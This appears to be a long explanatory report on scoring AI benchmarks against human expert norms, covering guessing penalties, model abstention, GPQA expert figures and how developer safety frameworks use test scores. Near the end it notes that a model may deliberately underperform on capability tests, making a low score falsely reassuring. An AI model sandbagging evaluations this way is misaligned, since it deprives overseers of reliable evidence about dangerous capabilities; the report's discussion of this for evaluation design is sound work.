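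GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51% on Humanity's Last Exam. At penalties of 10 or more, where answering requires at least 91% confidence, its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, was −0.688. When the researchers instead applied the threshold to its stated confidence and discarded the answers that fell short, its score rose to −0.004. The same procedure helped all ten models in that comparison, but too many of their confident answers were wrong for any of them to score above zero, the score for skipping every question.

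Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that GPT-5 mini responded to how the payoffs were worded but not to their numerical values. They asked it factual questions without answer options, offering 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether it would have been wrong. It had abstained on 48% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. When they raised the penalty from 1 to 100, that share was 47%, although answering now had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model was more than 99% confident.

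Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points increased the share to 78%. Abstaining then always scored higher than answering, since a right answer earned only 1 point, yet the model still gave about two-thirds of its correct answers. An evaluator who announces a penalty therefore can't assume that a model will work out the matching threshold.

Models do better when the instructions name the threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage. GPT-4o abstained more as the percentage rose, but it was far too cautious. At a threshold of 46%, it skipped about half the questions on which it was 80% confident. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that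 produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

They also found a direction in Gemma's internal activity that separated confident answers from unconfident ones, and pushed the activity one way or the other along it as the model answered. Abstention ranged from 66.5% when they lowered confidence to 7.0% when they raised it. Some internal signal of confidence therefore affects whether the model answers, but the model seems to weigh that signal against the stakes unreliably.

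Most of the models in these three studies are small or have since been replaced, so today's leading models may follow stated penalties better.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

Developers can also train a model to follow thresholds. An obvious method is to state a different threshold t with each training question and give the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the trained model behaved much the same at every threshold.

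*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO, a common training algorithm. For each question, GRPO samples a group of replies, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four replies are right and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the step leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, they are 1, 1, −9 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the step again produces 1, 1, −1 and −1. The size of the penalty affects the result only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

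He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% that the highest threshold required.

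The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, came closer to the target accuracy. Averaged over ten thresholds, it fell short by 0.2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, 7.2 on GPQA and 20.9 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The training questions covered mathematics and general knowledge, and the model seems to have estimated its chance of being right less accurately on obscure facts.

### How often leading models guess

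Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience on new models and reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The firm's figures from autumn 2026 show large differences between leading models.

| Model | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
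| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

These rates don't measure how much a model knows. A model that answers 95% of the questions correctly and gets the rest wrong has a rate of 100%, while one that declines every question has a rate of zero.

AA-Omniscience asks questions without answer options, so its percentages don't carry over to a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond. A guess at an obscure fact is nearly always wrong on AA-Omniscience and is scored as an error. On a four-option test, a quarter of blind guesses are scored as correct, and seeing plausible options might make a model more willing to answer.

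The difference in habits probably carries over to tests that let a model decline. Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon can each answer 80% of the questions on a four-option test without guessing, and that they guess blindly on 59% and 4% of the rest. Their number-right scores would be 83.0% and 80.2%, a gap of nearly three points that comes only from how often they guess. Formula scoring would give both 80% on average. If the test requires an answer to every question, the gap doesn't arise.

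### When models always answer and experts may skip

The same problem affects comparisons with people. Suppose a group of experts knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and skips the rest. A model knows 55% and guesses on the other 45%, so it scores 66.25% and the experts score 60%. Formula scoring leaves the experts at 60% and lowers the model to 55%, which puts the experts ahead. The earlier finding that the correction can't reorder test-takers was for tests on which everyone answered every question.

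This works because the experts in the example skipped only questions they knew nothing about. Kumaran and colleagues' results show what can happen otherwise. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, first requiring an answer to each and then allowing it to abstain, with a warning that some questions might have no right answer and that it was better to be safe. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and skipped 56.6%. These are its scores under different penalties:

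| Penalty for a wrong answer | Had to answer | Could abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (number-right scoring) | 63.7 | 30.0 |
| 1/3 (formula scoring) | 51.6 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 16.6 |
| 3 | −45.2 | −10.2 |

Both columns come from the same model, but if the first were a model's result and the second an expert norm, number-right scoring would show the model far ahead. Formula scoring narrows the gap only from 34 points to 26, because GPT-4o would have got about 60% of the skipped questions right. Skipping raises the score only when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.5 points.

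Applying the same formula to models and experts afterwards is therefore not enough if one side skipped questions on which it had partial knowledge. Both should be told the scoring rule before they start. The simplest fair rule is to require both to answer every question, which makes their number-right scores comparable. This removes the effect of differences in willingness to guess, but luck still affects both scores.

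If the tester also wants to know how well each side recognises its own limits, Zong and colleagues' two-step procedure would work for people too. Each test-taker answers or abstains under a stated penalty, then gives a best guess for every question they skipped. The first step shows how they behave when errors are penalised. Adding the guesses gives a score with no blanks, which the tester can compare with the score of a model that always answers.

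## How expert norms are built

An expert norm is the average score of a particular group tested under particular conditions. Changing the people, the time limit or the pay can move the norm as much as correcting for guessing does. For GPQA, published expert scores differ by 16 points.

### Choosing the people

In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise testers to start by asking which people to compare the model with, and why. Experts with plenty of time and web access might show the upper limit of what people can do. Novices in a hurry might resemble ordinary users without AI help. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found it very helpful to settle these details with the people who would use the results, including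 whether those people would worry if a model beat the comparison group.

Testers often define experts as people with PhDs, but the chemistry and biology norms in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also draw on professionals with equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know less about laboratory technique than a working biologist, which would lower the norm on questions about technique.

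It matters even more whether people answer only questions in their own specialty. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected human scores on AI tests, lists GPQA Diamond scores of 81.2% for experts in the subject of each question and 21.9% for skilled non-experts, who had or were pursuing PhDs in other subjects. If biology, physics and chemistry had equal shares of the questions, a typical scientist who took the whole test would score about (81.2 + 21.9 + 21.9)/3, or 42%. This figure is rough because the makers' choice of questions distorted both scores. But it suggests that few of the experts could reach the expert norm alone, since the norm describes a team in which everyone answers only the questions in their own subject.

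Some norms count every problem that a group's members solve between them. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the Lab lists 77% for average crowd workers and 98% for a panel under a rule that required only two participants to succeed. Its 35% for FrontierMath is the share of problems that several teams, 40 people in all, solved collectively.

Suppose five experts each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their average score is 60%, but at least three are right on 68% of the questions and at least one is right on 99%. If five people instead guess blindly on a four-option question, at least one is right 76% of the time, so a norm that credits any member's success has a chance baseline of 76% rather than 25%.

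Other norms are each based on one person. For MATH, the Lab lists 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and 40% for a computer science PhD student. The expert figure for MMLU, 89.8%, is an estimate from the paper that introduced the test.

Even with a fixed group of experts, the choice of average can decide whether a model outscores them. If five experts score 40%, 45%, 70%, 75% and 80%, their mean is 62% and their median is 70%, so a model at 65% is above the mean but below the median. The choice between individuals and committees can also matter. When the Lab placed people and models on one scale of capability, GPT-5 scored 2.81, above individual experts at 2.54 but below committees of experts at 2.97.

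### Time, tools and pay

For tests published in May 2024, AISI (2024) recruited experts who knew the question format and gave them web search and up to an hour per question. These conditions are generous, so the resulting norm should be close to what such experts can do without AI. Less time or no web search would have made the same experts look weaker and the models look stronger.

The way experts are paid can also lower a norm. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a scheme that paid a base rate for every answer and a bonus for each correct one. When a question looked too hard, some people typed a brief wrong answer and moved on, because they still got the base rate. To reduce the problem, the institute works with people it has known for a long time. Before large experiments, it also asks colleagues how they would earn the money without doing the work.

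A careless answer earns nothing on an open-ended test but is right a quarter of the time on a four-option test. Suppose experts know 70% of the answers and rush through a fifth of the questions without reading them. They would score 56% on an open-ended test. On a four-option test, they would score 77.5% on the questions they read, guessing when unsure, and 25% on the rest, for a total of 67%. The correction formula lowers 67% to 56%, which removes the gains from guessing but can't restore the 14 points the experts lost through lack of effort.

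Letting people skip questions has a similar effect, because they may skip some on which they would have done better than chance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen find it informative to separate the share of all questions answered correctly from the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A norm based only on attempted questions would overstate the ability of experts who skip the hard ones.

### What published norms leave out

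Readers often can't tell which of these choices the testers made. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines. They assessed each one with a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting such studies, which they based on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. This undermines many claims of "super-human" performance but doesn't show that they are false, because a poorly built norm can be too high as well as too low.

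*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, says developers should report how many people took the human test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. If they summarise the human results with something other than the mean, or the measure they used for the model, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. It found noticeable differences and suggests that developers could fix many of them by copying one another's best practices.

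Under the standard, a developer with no human norm should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models. One test without a norm is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. Its makers call it "expert-level" because subject experts wrote the questions, but the Lab's list of human scores has no entry for it. A norm would require specialists in each of those subjects. Without one, a score of 60% shows that a model can answer many hard questions, but not whether the relevant specialists would have answered more.

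### The expert figures for GPQA

Three expert figures for GPQA are in common use.

| Expert score | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | The test makers' experts | Probably the larger GPQA set |
| 69.7% | PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |
| 81.2% | The test makers' experts | Diamond |

Artificial Analysis gives scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, while the Lab gives 81.2% and 21.9%, so the two pairs can't describe the same people on the same questions. The 65% and 34% most likely describe the larger set, because the makers selected the Diamond questions for high expert scores and low non-expert ones. If so, anyone who compares a model's Diamond score with 65% is comparing results from two different sets of questions.

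According to R&D World, Stanford's 2026 AI Index uses the 81.2% figure and reports that models reached 93% in 2025.

The 69.7% comes from a separate group. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model, and found that o1 did better. The Lab gives their score as 69.7%, and a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* gives it as just under 70%.

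The choice of norm could decide whether a model from 2025 had passed the experts. Epoch AI measured Claude Opus 4.1 at 73.2% on Diamond, which is above the norms of 65% and 69.7% but well below the norm of 81.2%. It measured GPT-5 at 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. That is almost 15 points above OpenAI's experts but only 3.3 points, or 1.5 standard errors, above the test makers' experts. The choice matters less for the best current score, 96.3%, which is far above all three norms.

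An overall norm can also hide differences between subjects. When o1 answered each question once, it scored 77.3% overall, with 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If OpenAI's experts did about equally well in every subject, o1's whole lead came from physics, and it was behind them in chemistry. OpenAI said only that o1 was better at solving some problems that someone with a PhD would be expected to solve.

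### How selecting questions biases both norms

Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* describes how GPQA's makers had many experts review each question and had experts from other fields try the questions, to confirm that physicists, for example, found the chemistry questions hard. This is a good way to find difficult questions, but using the same people's answers to choose the questions and to calculate the norms biases both norms.

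Selecting questions that non-experts get wrong lowers their measured score, even if they are guessing blindly. Suppose three people guess on every four-option question, and the makers keep a question only if at least two of them get it wrong. The guessers score 25% on the full set. All three miss a question 42% of the time, and exactly one gets it right another 42% of the time, so the makers keep 84% of the questions. On half of the kept questions, nobody was right, and on the other half, one person in three was, so the guessers' score on the kept questions is 1/6, or 17%. If they answered those questions again with fresh guesses, they would score 25% on average.

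This is probably why the non-experts' 21.9% on Diamond is below the chance baseline. Tempting distractors may have lowered it too. Either way, new non-experts of the same ability would probably score higher.

For experts, the selection works in the other direction. Suppose each expert has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in the easier half of a test and a 40% chance for each question in the harder half, so the experts average 65%. If the makers keep only the questions that two experts both answered correctly, they keep 81% of the easier questions and 16% of the harder ones, so easier questions make up 84% of the new test.

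- The two experts whose answers decided the selection score 100% on it.
- New experts of the same ability score 82%.

The rise from 65% to 82% is real, because the selected questions suit experts better. The rest, from 82% to 100%, is luck that new experts wouldn't share, and some of it could come from guessing. On a four-option question that neither expert can answer, both guess correctly one time in 16, and the question passes the selection.

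The actual selection must have been less strict than this, or the makers' experts would have scored 100% on Diamond instead of 81.2%. It still favoured questions they had answered correctly, so new experts would probably score lower than 81.2%. The experts OpenAI recruited did score lower, at 69.7%, although they may also have been less specialised, been less motivated or had less time.

The 69.7% seems the fairer norm for Diamond, because nobody used those experts' answers to choose the questions. The 81.2% is still useful as a stricter test, since a model that clearly beats an inflated norm would also beat a fair one. The 59-point gap between the makers' experts and non-experts overstates how much expertise helps on these questions, because the selection raised the experts' score and lowered the non-experts' score.

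### The UK institute's open-ended norms

AISI avoids most of the guessing problem by asking questions without answer options, which puts the chance baseline close to zero. Its two main sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each have more than 280 open-ended questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say answers are typically 100 to 400 words long. They prefer this format partly because it resembles how people use chatbots and partly because models can't reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones.

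AISI's chart gives expert norms of 48% for chemistry and 38% for biology. The accompanying text gives PhD holders' scores as approximately 40–50% across the question sets. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives that same range as the average for biology PhD holders on the biology questions, directly above a caption that gives 38%. Somebody probably rounded 38% and 48% to a range for both subjects, which the later post then applied to biology alone. The 38% figure is more precise, and AISI used it to draw the chart.

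According to the report, models now exceed the expert baseline "by up to 60%". This figure is relative to the expert score, which the chart sets at 1.0, and the best biology model reaches about 1.6. The experts scored 38%, so the model scored about 61%, or 23 percentage points higher. Someone who read "60%" as percentage points would think the model scored 98%.

A ratio depends heavily on the expert norm used to calculate it. If the biology experts had really averaged 45%, the same model score of 61% would be only about 35% above them. A lower norm also raises the highest possible ratio. A perfect score would be 163% above the biology norm but only 108% above the chemistry norm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives expert norms of 42%, 48% and 64% for three sets of questions with images. On the third set, even a perfect score would be only 56% above the norm.

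The models' largest lead over experts in the report is on questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. The expert norm was 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher. That implies a model score of nearly 84%, or a lead of about 40 percentage points.

Open-ended answers can still earn undeserved credit if the grading is lenient. In its 2024 tests, AISI had a language model grade answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Of the answers that human graders had judged incorrect, the model marked fewer than 1% as correct. It was less reliable on what counted as partially correct, with an agreement with human graders of 0.52 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), compared with 0.8 between human graders. AISI has since improved the grader.

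A grader could also distort the norm by treating people's answers differently from models'. For example, it might mark down an expert's two-sentence answer but reward a model for covering every point at length. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen check for this by comparing the share of answers the automatic grader marks correct with the share human experts mark correct, separately for people and for each model.

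Because the open-ended norms contain almost no lucky guesses, they can't be compared directly with multiple-choice norms. OpenAI's experts scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, and AISI's biology experts scored 38%. Luck explains part of that gap of nearly 32 points, since correcting for guessing among four options lowers 69.7% to 59.6%. The correction is larger for weaker groups. It lowers the 34.5% that the Lab lists for crowd workers on MMLU to 12.7%.

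Guessing can raise experts' scores as well as models', so an evaluator who wants to measure experts' knowledge has to correct for their lucky guesses too.

### The margin of error from a few experts

In AISI's 2024 tests, two experts answered each question in one set, and three answered each question in two others. In the remaining set, 11 experts each answered some of the questions. Panels this small are common because specialists are expensive, but the resulting norms have a wide margin of error.

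Suppose that three experts each answer the same 100 questions and score 50%, 60% and 70%. The norm is their average, 60%. It depends heavily on which experts were chosen, because an expert who is stronger than average will do better on most of the test, and each expert contributes a third of the norm. Treating the 300 answers as independent, as if each came from a different person, gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/300), or 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 54% to 66%, which is too narrow.

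The evaluator should use the spread between experts' scores to estimate how the norm would change with other experts. The standard deviation of the three scores is 10 points, so the standard error of their mean is 10/√3, or 5.8 points. Because three scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, statisticians multiply the standard error by 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. The 95% interval is then 60 ± 25, or 35% to 85%, which would include a model's score of 80%.

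| Experts | Standard error of the norm | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 points | ±25 points |
| 5 | 4.5 points | ±12 points |
| 11 | 3.0 points | ±7 points |
| 30 | 1.8 points | ±4 points |

All four rows assume a standard deviation of 10 points between experts. Adding questions would not narrow these margins much, because the main source of uncertainty is the variation between experts. The margins apply to other experts taking the same test and don't account for how well its questions represent the subject.

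Models' scores are usually more precise than expert norms. Epoch AI's standard errors for eight models on GPQA Diamond range from 2.0 to 3.2 points. Evaluators can run a model on every question many times, as AISI does, but they rarely ask a specialist to take the same test twice.

OpenAI claimed that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 77.3% to their 69.7%, a lead of 7.6 points. With one answer per question, the standard errors would be roughly 3.0 points for o1 and 3.3 for the experts, and the standard error of the difference would be 4.4. The lead is 1.7 times that, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96. Allowing for differences between experts would weaken the claim further, but both sides answered the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison might strengthen it. This uncertainty no longer matters for later models, since a score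 of 96.3% is 15 points above even the 81.2% norm, or nearly five standard errors by the same method.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend calculating in advance how many people a study needs to detect a given difference. With a standard deviation of 10 points, five experts may be enough to show that a model leads by 30 points, but not that it leads by 5.

### Representative samples

School testing programmes build norms from far larger samples than expert panels do. In *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Fang and Oberski (2024) compared two AI models with pupils in their eighth year of school, using TIMSS 2011, an international survey of mathematics and science. Fifty-six countries and regions took part. Each typically tested about 4,000 pupils from about 150 schools, enough to keep the standard error of its average within 0.035. Because the organisers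 chose schools and pupils at random, the averages describe national populations of pupils, not only those who sat the test.

TIMSS had released 88 mathematics questions, of which 48 were multiple-choice and 40 were open-ended. Nguyen and colleagues used the 3PL, which has a guessing parameter, for the multiple-choice questions and models without that parameter for the rest. The question parameters came from the pupils' answers, so the researchers accounted for how often weak pupils guessed each question correctly. They then estimated the abilities of GPT-4 with Vision and Gemini-Pro-Vision on the pupils' scale.

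GPT-4 came first whether the researchers used the percentage of right answers or the fitted abilities. With percentages, its 95% interval did not overlap with that of South Korea, which came second. With fitted abilities, the intervals were wider and overlapped. Nguyen and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that the difference was no longer statistically significant, but two such intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Switching from percentages to fitted abilities also meant that Hungary fell from 11th to 16th place and Gemini rose from 8th to 7th.

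Most fields have no norms based on a random sample of their experts. To build them, a tester would need a list of, say, all practising chemists with PhDs and would then have to persuade a random sample of them to spend hours on a test. In practice, testers recruit people they can reach and afford, and nobody knows how those people compare with the rest of the profession.

### Percentiles

A percentile is the share of a group that a test-taker outscored, so it depends on who is in the group. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the percentile when everyone answers every question.

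OpenAI's o1 announcement, for example, describes a version of o1 trained for programming contests. It did better than 93% of competitors in simulated contests on Codeforces, a competition website, but ranked in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The tasks and rules differed, but so did the opponents. Anyone can register on Codeforces, while countries send their best school-age programmers to the Olympiad.

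Percentiles also stretch some differences and compress others. GPT-4o's Codeforces rating was 808, o1-preview's was 1,258 and o1's was 1,673. The 450-point gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview raised the percentile from 11 to 62, while the 415-point gain from o1-preview to o1 raised it only from 62 to 89.

The number of attempts can matter as much as who is in the comparison group. OpenAI's claim that o1 placed among the top 500 US students on AIME, a mathematics exam, rests on a score of 13.9 out of 15. OpenAI got this score by generating 1,000 answers per problem and using a trained scoring system to choose among them. With one attempt per problem, which is what the students had, o1 averaged 11.1.

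The best-known dispute of this kind concerned GPT-4. In 2023, OpenAI said that the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. The researcher Eric Martínez objected that this percentile seemed to come from a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. He estimated that the same score would put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among people who passed.

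### Cut scores set by judges

Licensing exams usually set a fixed pass mark instead of using percentiles. One way to set it is the Angoff method, in which a panel of judges pictures a candidate who only just deserves to pass. Each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

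On a multiple-choice exam, these estimates have to include lucky guesses. If the borderline candidate knows the answer to a four-option question 40% of the time and otherwise guesses blindly, the probability of a right answer is 0.40 + 0.60/4, or 55%. A judge who considered only knowledge would write 40%, and if the whole panel did this for every question, the pass mark would be 15 points too low. An estimate below 25% makes sense only when the judge expects a wrong option to draw candidates away from the right one. Alternatively, the organisers can ask judges about knowledge alone and compare the resulting mark with chance-corrected scores, since a raw score of 55% on four-option questions corrects to 40%.

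This method lets a few judges set a pass mark for an AI test without hundreds of hours of testing. But the judges are imagining a person, and the Lab points out that a person who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer an everyday common-sense question, while AI models often do better on the chemistry. A model could therefore reach the pass mark while lacking basic knowledge that the judges took for granted.

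One way to test a cut score is to see whether work that scores above it succeeds in practice. AISI uses a ten-point scale to grade laboratory instructions written by models. A score below five means that an essential component is missing. AISI then had selected instructions tried in a real laboratory to check whether the grades matched what was feasible.

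## How safety frameworks use these scores

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that set out their capability thresholds and the safeguards that apply at each. The thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help or what the model could do by itself, but developers often judge whether a model has reached a threshold by comparing its test scores with an expert norm.

### How developers define capability thresholds

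OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Counterfactual assistance means help beyond what novices could have got from the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process with suitable equipment and no human involvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

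None of the numbers in these thresholds are test scores. A model meets one definition of Critical for self-improvement if it brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The High threshold for biology and chemistry doesn't specify how many novices the model must be able to help. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that it could mean 0.01% of them or all of them. No score could show that a model had crossed a threshold this vague, though a very low score might show that it hadn't.

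Other developers define their thresholds in a similar way. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for Epoch AI of eight AI companies' biological risk tests, describes Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) as a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and also defines them by what a model could help people do.

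The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't set a pass mark either. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, companies should define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and test models with scientific rigour. The chapter lists several test methods, including question-and-answer tests, adversarial testing and trials with people. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has published a template for company frameworks based mainly on this chapter. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained in a separate governance framework how its practices align with the code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

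One recent proposal would rely more directly on a measurement. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged rival companies to adopt perplexity as a common measure of capability and to agree on shared safety limits. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. It involves no answer options to guess from, but it provides little information about any particular danger.

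### From a score to a decision

OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the panel may conclude that the model has reached neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. Otherwise, it can recommend safeguards or ask for a closer investigation, such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The scores are one input to the panel's "holistic judgment", and company leaders make the final decision.

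OpenAI's decision about its model Astra followed this pattern. OpenAI first concluded from test results and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities. On September 1, 2026, after more evidence and further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases the designation on the model's ability to discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step guidance, when given suitable tools and access. The safeguards included monitoring of the model's reasoning and stricter isolation during development.

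The written thresholds may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because Astra had come close to Critical (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### A cut-off at a fraction of the expert norm

A developer could set an indicative threshold at, say, 80% of the experts' score. Correcting for guessing then changes where that threshold falls.

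Let *e* be the experts' number-right score, *c* the chance baseline and *f* the chosen fraction. Without correction, the cut-off is *fe*. To apply the same fraction to corrected scores, the developer multiplies the corrected norm, (e − c)/(1 − c), by *f*. Converting the result back to a number-right score gives

c + f(e − c) = fe + c(1 − f)

The correction therefore raises the cut-off by c(1 − f). This table shows its effect when experts score 60% on a four-option test.

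| Fraction of the expert norm | Cut-off without correction | Cut-off with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 42.5% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 53% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.2 | 72% | 67% |

At f = 1, correcting for guessing doesn't change the cut-off. Below the expert norm, the uncorrected cut-off is lower and therefore more cautious. For example, a model that scores 50% would cross the uncorrected cut-off of 48% but not the corrected one of 53%. Above the norm, the corrected cut-off is the lower and more cautious of the two.

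An uncorrected cut-off at 80% of the norm also requires less than 80% of the experts' knowledge. If everyone either knows an answer or guesses blindly, experts who score 60% know 47% of the answers, and a model that scores 48% knows 31%, about two-thirds as many. With an uncorrected cut-off at half the norm, a blind guesser would pass a 100-question test about 15% of the time.

The size of the shift depends on the format but not on how well the experts did. At f = 0.8, it is 5 points with four options, 2 points with ten, and less than 1 point on a five-option select-all test. Uncertainty about the norm can easily be larger than this shift. If the norm comes from five experts and has a margin of error of 12 points, a cut-off at 80% of the norm has a margin of almost 10 points, about twice the shift for four options.

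### Why low scores say more than high ones

A model can't help someone through a difficult procedure if it lacks knowledge that the procedure requires. A low score on a good test of that knowledge is therefore evidence that the model isn't dangerous in that way. A high score removes one reason to think the model is harmless, but the person may still lack equipment, manual skill or the ability to notice when the model is wrong.

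Some invented probabilities show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose a model has a 10% chance, before testing, of being able to give dangerous practical help. On a certain test, 95% of the models that could give such help would outscore experts, but so would 60% of those that couldn't.

- If the model scores below the experts, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.4%.
- If it scores above them, the chance rises only to 15%.

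Ho and Berg also consider poor performance on the published biology tests a good sign that a model adds little risk, but find strong performance "highly ambiguous". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, the October 2025 comparison of three developers' reports, similarly treats a score below the expert norm as a natural threshold for ruling out risk.

Poor testing weakens this use of a low score, but lucky guesses don't, since on average they raise the score. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, with the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what someone might later get the model to do. A model may also underperform on purpose, which would make a low score falsely reassuring.

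Once models outscore experts on a test, developers can no longer use it to rule out dangerous capabilities. Ho and Berg report that by June 2025, models had come close to the maximum on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk and had clearly passed the expert norms. In early 2023, models had mostly scored below those norms. Question-and-answer tests with automatic grading still made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

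### What three reports from 2025 left out

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The standard covers how developers report a test, so a report on a poor test could still meet every criterion. Its summary checklist includes the question format and the scoring method but not the chance baseline. Readers can work out the baseline from the format only if the report also gives the number of answer options.

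*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies this standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus report met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19 for its best-documented test. None of the three gave an example question or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

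The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. When the reviewers added expert norms from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But the reviewers note that the experts took a harder version of one test, the Virology Capabilities Test, in which they had to select every correct option while Gemini had to choose only one.

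The version used matters a great deal on this test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped create. OpenAI's report on o3 used the single-answer version, and SecureBio later tested the same models on the select-all version.

| | Single answer | Select all |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |
| Experts | | 22.1% |

When both answer in the same format, o3 scores about twice as high as the experts. Comparing its 59% with the experts' 22.1%, which come from different formats, would put the ratio at 2.7. The single-answer version also didn't show o3's improvement over o1. The two models' scores were equal, so correcting for guessing wouldn't have shown it either. The two versions had slightly different questions, so format may not explain the whole difference.

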